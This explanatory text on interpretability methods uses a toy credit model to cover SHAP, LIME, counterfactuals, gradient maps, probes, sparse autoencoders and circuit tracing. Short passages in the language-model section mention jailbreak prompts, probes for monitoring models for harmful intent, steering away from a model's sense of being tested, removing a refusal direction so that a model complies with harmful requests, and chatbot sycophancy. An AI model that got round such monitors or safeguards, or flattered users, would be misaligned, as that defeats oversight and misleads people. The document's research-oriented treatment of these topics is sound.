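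Correlated features cause trouble in tables as well. Suppose nearly all of the toy bank's past borrowers had either both problems or neither. The formulas 5 + 35L, 5 + 35U and 5 + 10L + 5U + 20LU would then fit the records about equally well. The first attributes all the extra risk to late payments, and the second attributes it all to card use. All three are readable, but someone with high card use and no late payments would get a loan under the first, which puts their risk at 5%, and be refused under the second, which puts it at 40%. The bank can see exactly how a readable model uses a feature, but the feature's real effect on risk may be different.

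Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. A model with FICO's 23 features has 23 curves, which a validator could study in an afternoon, but there are 253 possible pairwise interactions. Pursuing accuracy makes models larger still. The EBM rating of 1,254 on TabArena is for a combination of several EBMs with different settings, while the default version is rated 1,191. Billa and colleagues measured readability only through proxies such as tree size, because they saw no objective way to compare it across different kinds of model. None of these benchmarks tests whether people understand the models.

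For some tasks a readable model is not worth the effort. Later in the interview on AIhub, Rudin accepts black boxes for things like advertising or labelling pictures of dogs, where mistakes do little harm, and for outputs that a person can check afterwards.

A company may not want a readable model even when it works, because a short formula is easy to copy. The Duke-led team wondered whether FICO might prefer a "secret sauce", and admitted that its entry had perhaps served FICO's customers better than it served FICO. Equifax and Wells Fargo had both developed explainable credit models by 2021 but kept them proprietary.

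Even a simple model can be a black box to everyone outside the company if the company keeps it secret. A well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of relying partly on race. According to AAAI, the main US association of AI researchers, the accusation is hard to prove because the program's details are proprietary, and parts of ProPublica's analysis are questionable. A bank can still benefit from a readable model that it keeps secret, because its own validators and loan officers can check it, but applicants it refuses have to trust the bank's account of what the model contains.

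## Explaining the decisions of a model that people cannot read

A bank may still use a black-box model because the vendor keeps the formula secret or because a tabular foundation model predicts much better than any model the staff can read. The bank then has to explain refusals with post hoc methods, most of which require only the ability to query the model and see its outputs.

Suppose the bank can no longer see the four rows of the toy credit model but can still ask for any borrower's predicted risk. The applicant has late payments (L) and high card use (U), and the model predicts a risk of 40%.

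### Shapley values

In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's share of what a team earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this idea. The features are the players, and the difference between the prediction for the applicant and a starting prediction is what they share. Each feature's Shapley value is its contribution to that difference.

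The calculation switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time and notes how far the prediction moves at each step. The order matters, so the calculation goes through every order and averages the results. Starting from a borrower with neither problem, whose risk is 5%, there are two orders:

| Order | Points added by L | Points added by U |
|---|---|---|
| L first, then U | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
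| U first, then L | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | **20** | **15** |

The two values add up to 35, the whole rise from 5% to 40%. The 20 points that arise only when both problems occur together go half to each feature. For n features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where F is the set of all features and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the applicant's values for the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

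The bank might prefer to compare the applicant with its borrowers in general. Suppose they are spread evenly over the four rows. An unknown feature now takes its average effect over all borrowers, which gives four values:

- Nothing known: (5 + 15 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 17.5
- Only L known: (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5
- Only U known: (10 + 40) / 2 = 25
- Both known: 40

Late payments add 10 points if they come first (27.5 − 17.5) and 15 if they come second (40 − 25), an average of 12.5. High card use adds 7.5 or 12.5, an average of 10. The two averages add up to the 22.5-point difference between the average borrower and the applicant.

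Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three attractive properties at once. They add up to the prediction, they assign zero to a missing feature, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the proof takes as given v, the function that assigns a value to each combination of features. Both calculations satisfy the three properties, so the user has to choose v.

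Exact calculation soon takes a lot of computing time, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, and FICO's 23 features produce about 8.4 million. Software therefore uses a sample of the combinations or shortcuts for particular types of model, such as trees.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

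1. Rewrite the case as a list of items that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the case with some items removed at random.
3. Ask the black box for its prediction on each copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are more like the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few items to these predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

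In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here f is the black box, x is the original case, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the list of items in z. D measures the distance between x and z, σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Ω keeps g short.

The toy applicant has only four possible copies. Suppose they all appear equally often, and each problem removed from a copy cuts its weight to a quarter. The best-fitting sum then gives 26 points to late payments and 21 to high card use. It puts the applicant's risk at 39.2%, which is close, but the risk of a borrower with neither problem at −7.8%, which is impossible. This error is acceptable in LIME because the sum is meant to be accurate only near the applicant.

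The coefficients depend on σ. They are 20 and 15 if all four copies count equally, and they approach 30 and 25 as the weight shifts towards the applicant's closest neighbours. Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights that makes the fit return Shapley values exactly, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. For the toy applicant, the sum then matches the 5% and 40% rows exactly and misses each of the other two rows by 10 points.

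The user also chooses the number of items and what counts as an item, and a bad choice can hide the real reason. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of image patches could explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs can give different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable in its own application, and notes that the shortcuts for trees also make SHAP less computationally demanding.

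LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

### Counterfactual explanations

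A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. Their method searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and receives the desired score y′:

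$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The program starts from random values of x′ and adjusts them to reduce the total. It then raises λ, which gives more weight to the gap between the model's score and the desired score, and repeats the search until the gap is small enough. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, and an applicant may find it useful to see more than one.

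Most of the judgement goes into the distance d, as Wachter and colleagues found with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. They asked what would give each student an average score. With plain squared distance, the program proposed fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it proposed changing one student's earlier grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. The answers became sensible once they divided each change by how much that feature normally varies:

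$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. Using this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual included being white, which showed that the network's score depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach a different result.

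For the toy applicant, removing either problem gets the loan approved. Each is a single change, so the bank has to decide which counts as closer. A distance measure that accounts for how quickly people can change things would rank card use first.

### Gradient maps for images

A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to try removing every combination of them. A user with access to a neural network's internal calculations can instead compute its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use a single backward pass through the network to compute the gradient of the score for one label, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. They ignore the sign, keep the largest value among each pixel's colour channels and display the results as a picture. The brightest pixels are those where a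 small change would affect the score most.

That differs from asking which pixels produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real input x:

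$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results add up to the difference between the two outputs, as Shapley values do. For the toy formula 5 + 10L + 5U + 20LU, starting with neither problem present, they are also 20 for L and 15 for U.

The two methods can disagree, however. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed integrated gradients, consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, £1,000 based on income and £3,000 based on collateral. Integrated gradients attribute the whole £1,000 to income, because the income limit is the smaller one all along the path from zero. Shapley values attribute £500 to each limit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

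The baseline and path are also choices. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a black baseline, dark pixels get almost no credit even when they matter. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths satisfy most of the same mathematical conditions as the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only the straight path treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

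Two other methods make the maps easier to read. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients, according to *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021). Grad-CAM uses the grids of activity inside the network, usually in the last layer that still keeps track of position. It averages the label's gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive parts, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). This produces a coarse heatmap of the regions that support the label.

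A map that looks sensible may still be unreliable. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), all seven methods tested in a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays did significantly worse than radiologists. Readers cannot tell from a bad map whether the method misrepresented the network or the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

### Different answers to one refusal

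The methods have produced five results for the same applicant. The gradient in the table treats each yes-or-no answer as a number that can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Method | L | U | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, starting from neither problem | 20 | 15 | How did the risk get from 5% to 40%? |
| Shapley values, starting from the average borrower | 12.5 | 10 | How did it get from 17.5% to 40%? |
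| LIME, with the weights used above | 26 | 21 | Which simple sum fits best near this applicant? |
| Gradient | 30 | 25 | How fast does the risk change here if one feature changes? |
| Counterfactual | Remove it | Or remove it | What would have got the loan approved? |

All of these answers are calculated correctly. The two sets of Shapley values divide different totals, 35 points and 22.5. The gradients add up to 55, more than the applicant's whole risk, because each includes all 20 points of the joint effect. The counterfactual is the only answer that uses the bank's 20% limit. If the bank lowered the limit to 12%, removing the high card use would no longer be enough, because it leaves a risk of 15%. The other four rows would stay the same.

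People make mistakes when they take the answer to one question as the answer to another. A loan officer who sees that an explanation attributes 15 percentage points of a 40% predicted risk to high card use might subtract them and tell the applicant that lower card use would still leave a risk of 25%, too high for a loan. With lower card use, the model would actually predict 15%, which is low enough for a loan.

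### Correlated features and borrowers who do not exist

The Shapley calculation for the average borrower filled in unknown answers as if late payments and card use were unrelated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the marginal approach. The conditional approach averages only over borrowers who share the applicant's known features. The two approaches give the same result if the features are independent, which is rare in credit records.

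In the extreme case, half the bank's borrowers have both problems and half have neither, so the average risk is 22.5%. Under the marginal approach, late payments get 10 points and high card use gets 7.5. Under the conditional approach, if someone has one problem, they must also have the other, so the first one learned raises the prediction to 40%. The feature that comes first gets all 17.5 points, so each gets 8.75 on average.

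The conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. If the formula were 5 + 35L, high card use would still get 8.75 points, because it reveals that the borrower also has late payments. The marginal approach avoids this but relies on predictions for borrowers with only one problem, and this population has none. Suppose the model had predicted 35% instead of 15% for someone with late payments alone. No real borrower's prediction would change, yet the marginal values would move from 10 and 7.5 to 15 and 2.5. A model's owner can exploit this kind of freedom to make explanations misleading.

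Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical. A bank should check which version its software uses. The marginal version, which treats features as independent, is better for learning what the formula does with a feature, provided the bank also checks how many of the invented borrowers could exist. Other methods also use invented cases. LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and integrated gradients uses partly darkened images of a kind that may not have appeared in the network's training data.

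Correlation also makes rankings unstable, since equally good models such as 5 + 35L and 5 + 35U put different features first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. If the ranking is faithful to each model, it must change when the bank retrains and gets the other model. The bank can avoid this by leaving closely correlated features unranked and reporting them as a group.

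### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

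The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position.

Some of the disagreement between explanation methods is to be expected, because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure sensitivity to small changes. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and both estimate contributions relative to a baseline. Most of the disagreement among these four methods was between the two pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90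 when both worked with patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

One response is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), by researchers at the company Arthur and the University of Maryland, makes agreement part of the training goal, with a setting for how much it counts. This would leave a bank with fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree without either answering the applicant's question.

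Later work suggests that a bank has to check whether an explanation is faithful on its own model and records, because choosing the best method is not enough. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models and found that models with matching predictions could get different attributions. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes features one at a time on 32 datasets. The quality of explanations seemed to depend most on the complexity of the data and the distribution of the features.

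### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues at two universities and Google DeepMind proved a limit on what anyone can learn from attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

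The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a range, with some baseline values outside the small interval the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include almost any shape outside that interval, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls as the applicant's debt grows slightly. Any rule for deciding this from the attribution alone has a sensitivity, its worst-case chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and a specificity, its worst-case chance of not reporting a fall when there is none. The theorem states that

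$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses a single feature. If the model predicts a 10% risk at a baseline of no debt and 30% at the applicant's debt, completeness fixes the attribution at 20 percentage points, whether the risk is still rising at that level of debt or peaked at a lower level and is now falling.

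The theorem does not cover the toy model, because its features are yes-or-no, but the model has the same weakness. Suppose a second model predicts 5% for an applicant with neither problem and 40% for one with both, as before, but 30% for late payments alone and 25% for high card use alone. With neither problem as the starting point, its Shapley values are again 20 and 15. Yet fixing either problem alone gets the applicant a loan under the first model but not under the second.

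A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions usually work on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset. For each test case, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions would have predicted how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on the images. The image test matters less because it treated single pixels as features, which few users would ask about.

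The theorem limits what someone can infer about a model's behaviour near one case from a complete and linear attribution, without further knowledge of the model. This is narrower than the reading by Sarpong and Commey, who take the theorem as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

These methods still answer a narrower question. Shapley values correctly divide the gap between two predictions, whatever the model does elsewhere. This may be useful for a notice of reasons, where the CFPB accepts comparisons with an average applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and that most methods work on linear models. But answering the narrower question does not help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

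Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, last revised 30 November 2026) reach a similar result by another route in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. If the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient also knows a maximum depth for the tree.

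How much a counterfactual tells an applicant depends on whether the search found the closest one. If it did, the applicant learns that every smaller change would have left the decision as it was. Otherwise, the applicant learns only the decision at one point, and if the model is complicated, a small further change could reverse it. Practical search programs rarely guarantee that they find the closest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations reasonable for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional false lead does little harm, but they want explanations for high-stakes decisions to come with information about how simple or stable the model is.

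### Choosing a method by the question

The bank first has to decide whether to use a post hoc method. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, advises developers to prefer readable models whenever performance allows. If the bank needs a black box, it should choose a method that answers the question it wrote down when it set its goal.

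Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to a few hidden choices, each of which settles a question such as "compared to what?" or "what does it mean for a feature to be absent?" They want every study to report these choices along with the result. Combined with the limits that Bilodeau and Günther and their colleagues found, this suggests the following matches:

| Question | Method | What to decide and report |
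|---|---|---|
| What would have got me the loan? | Counterfactual | Which features the person can change, and how to measure distance |
| Why is my risk higher than other people's? | Shapley values | Who the other people are, and how the method fills in absent features |
| Does the model respond to this feature here? | Direct queries that vary the feature | How far to vary it, and what to hold fixed |
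| What would a tiny change do? | Gradient | The units of each feature |
| Which parts of this image support the label? | Grad-CAM, or LIME with patches | The layer, or the size of the patches |
| Where should a developer look for faults? | LIME or another quick method | How to confirm a suspicion afterwards |

Direct queries should be used more often than they are. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend them whenever the question is precise enough, because the model's predictions are then sufficient to answer it. Direct queries can require many evaluations of the model. In one example with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank can easily run that many on its own model, but they could be expensive if a vendor charges for each score.

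The bank can also query the model to make a counterfactual more dependable. Before it tells an applicant that a card balance of £500 would have been low enough, it can test every balance from zero to £500, along with small changes in income and other debts. If the model approves the loan in every case, the bank can describe the whole range in its letter: "With any balance up to £500, we would have granted the loan, even if your income had been slightly lower."

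## Looking inside large neural networks

The methods described so far explain a single number, such as a predicted risk of 40%. Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot built on a large language model, and the refused applicant asks it how to get the loan next time. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates each one from all the text before it. A feature attribution would need a separate set of scores for every token in the answer, with one score for each earlier token. A 200-token question and a 300-token answer would require about 105,000 scores.

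Someone who read all the scores would still learn only which words influenced the answer, and many of those would be the chatbot's own earlier words. If the chatbot advises the applicant to close a credit card, high scores for "card" and "refused" do not show whether the model worked out how closing it would affect the applicant's risk or repeated advice common on the internet.

Researchers examine what a model calculates on the way to its answer. Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token. Dozens of layers read these lists in turn and add to the numbers in them. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and layers of neurons process the information within each list. After the last layer, the model converts a token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. The lists at the layers in between are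 the model's internal activity, and anyone with the model's weights can record them.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from this activity. To build a probe for complaints, the bank would collect messages labeled as complaints or non-complaints, run them through the chatbot's model and record the activity h at one layer. It would then fit a logistic regression to the labels, as it would for a credit score, but with h as the input instead of features such as late payments. The probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and the bank could use the highest score to judge the whole message.

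People still have to choose the property a probe tests for, label the examples and decide what a high score means. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but later layers may never use it.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on a property that is hard to define, whether a user intends harm. They used 4,046 training prompts and Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text inside an innocent request, such as one to count the words in the text. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and included jailbreaks absent from the training data, but the probe's AUC was still about 0.999. The team had not expected such a simple method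 to do so well, and suggested using probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour because they take little computation.

Even a very good probe raises many false alarms when the property is rare. Suppose 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily chats are harmful, and the probe catches 99% of harmful chats but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 110 chats, about 100 of them harmless. Staff could manage to read that many, but if the bank automatically blocked every flagged customer, most of the customers it blocked would have done nothing wrong.

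### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in the internal activity that corresponds to some concept. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

$$w = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the concept}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it})$$

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, which average (3, 1) for complaints and (1, 1) for other messages. The concept vector is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). To score a new message with activity (2.5, 4), the bank multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 5.

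Researchers can also change the activity and observe the effect, which a probe's score alone does not show. Adding a multiple of the vector, known as steering, pushes the model towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the model away. Anthropic's researchers, for example, subtracted the direction for being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity. Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that a single direction controls a model's refusals, which researchers can test by removing the direction and checking whether the model starts complying with harmful requests.

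A person still has to check what the vector captures. If all the bank's example complaints came from angry customers, the difference in averages would include anger, and steering with it might make the chatbot rude.

MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes a tool built by researchers at the MIT Media Lab that displays concept vectors to people designing their own chatbots. For each trait, such as empathy, toxicity or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the researchers compare the model's activity when a prompt asks for the trait with its activity when a prompt asks for the opposite. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the tool measures how far the resulting activity lies along each trait's vector and shows the results in a circular chart before the first conversation.

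The team found that people overestimated their chatbots' good traits and underestimated potentially harmful ones, such as sycophancy. That is a good reason to offer a preview. A bank's product manager could use one to notice that an instruction to "keep customers happy" also makes flattery more likely. But the chart shows the model's activity before a customer has written anything, and that activity may change during a long conversation.

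### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors find only concepts that someone has thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders search for internal features without a list of concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate concepts that seem to share neurons, though Cammarata now disputes that concepts share neurons. The usual explanation for this sharing is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many neurons.

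An autoencoder converts the activity x into a much longer list z of internal features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a function that keeps a value if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one internal feature. Training minimises

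$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, the penalty for each additional feature.

Suppose a customer's message produces the activity (3.1, 4.0), and the autoencoder has three internal features with these directions:

| Internal feature | Direction |
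|---|---|
| Loans | (1, 0) |
| Complaints | (0, 1) |
| Complaints about loans | (0.6, 0.8) |

It could rebuild the activity exactly with 3.1 units of "loans" and 4.0 of "complaints". The error would be zero and two features would be active, so the loss would be 2λ. It could also use 5 units of "complaints about loans" alone, which gives (3.0, 4.0). The squared error would be 0.01 and the loss 0.01 + λ. If λ is 0.1, the single feature has the lower loss, at 0.11 compared with 0.20. If λ is 0.001, the two features have the lower loss, at 0.002 compared with 0.011.

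The message and the model are the same in both cases, so whether the model "has" a concept of complaints about loans depends partly on a setting the researchers chose. Real autoencoders are far larger, and Jørgensen and Hansen used some with about 131,000 internal features, of which about ten were active at a time.

The features come without names, so another language model usually reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be in new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Smith and colleagues warn that averaging scores over all features can overstate how interpretable an autoencoder is, because features that are active very often tend to be the hardest to interpret. They recommend giving these features more weight.

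A low reconstruction error does not show that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained four advanced types of autoencoder on it. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Barez and colleagues list other common faults, including features that never become active, duplicates, and features that change when researchers repeat training from a different random start.

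### Comparisons with simpler methods

The DeepMind team was disappointed with classifiers built on internal features, partly because of Smith and colleagues' test of detecting harmful intent. A classifier using a single feature could not fit even the training prompts. One using about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap for single features.

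The autoencoder had also discarded useful information. A probe trained on the rebuilt activity scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original. The team could not tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the relevant concepts or whether "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few simple concepts.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, compared methods more broadly. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, drawn from the labels of existing autoencoder features. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The methods had to detect the concept in new text and steer the model towards it while the model answered ordinary requests. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic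 mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| The team's own method, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
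| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

Telling the model to include the concept was by far the best way to steer it. Methods that were good at detection were not always good at steering, as the probe's two scores show. Integrated gradients did worse than random guessing at detection.

The detection scores are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they appear. When the researchers used the training examples to choose the feature, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the labels caused much of the low score. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The detection test may also have been too easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

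Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would also improve steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for internal features that were active in posts with a given tag. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of extra training that scored 0.615 on AxBench, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches for each subject, so a bank that needs to steer one particular concept may not find a feature that matches it as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage", more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

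The best argument for autoencoders is that they can reveal something nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues learned from one that their harmless training prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too.

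But even this advantage is in doubt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar faults in datasets. They also combined autoencoder classifiers with ordinary ones and got no consistent improvement over combinations of ordinary classifiers alone.

A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the wider complaint that looking inside networks has not improved them. Its examples include Zeiler and Fergus, who found a more accurate image network by using their own method to inspect an existing one, and the discovery of small copying mechanisms called induction heads, which helped researchers design other types of language model. These are fair examples of useful research, but none depends on sparse autoencoders. A bank should start with a probe if it can say what it is worried about,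 and has a better reason to pay for an autoencoder if its chatbot misbehaves and nobody can guess why.

### Tracing a calculation

A list of active features does not explain how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for tracing these steps in a single response:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons calculate. Each internal feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
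2. Put the transcoder in place of the neurons. The result is a replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and keep the original model's attention fixed. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2.
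5. Remove features and connections that have little effect on the output.
6. Suppress or swap features in the original model and check that its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The output is an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by arrows. A person has to work out what each feature means by reading example passages, group similar features, and judge which paths matter. Removing the weaker features typically cuts the total number of features tenfold while keeping 80% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows can remain.

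*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

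The researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only if the researchers changed them at the line break. The model had therefore selected candidates for the rhyme in advance. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

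These experiments are good evidence for particular mechanisms, because the researchers changed the original model and got the results they had predicted. But they cover only a small part of what the model does. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are the successes. For a smaller research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, before any correction for errors. The test left out the easiest cases, since it used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%.

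Because the attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. The corrected replacement model matches the original's output by design, so this match is not evidence that the two models use the same steps.

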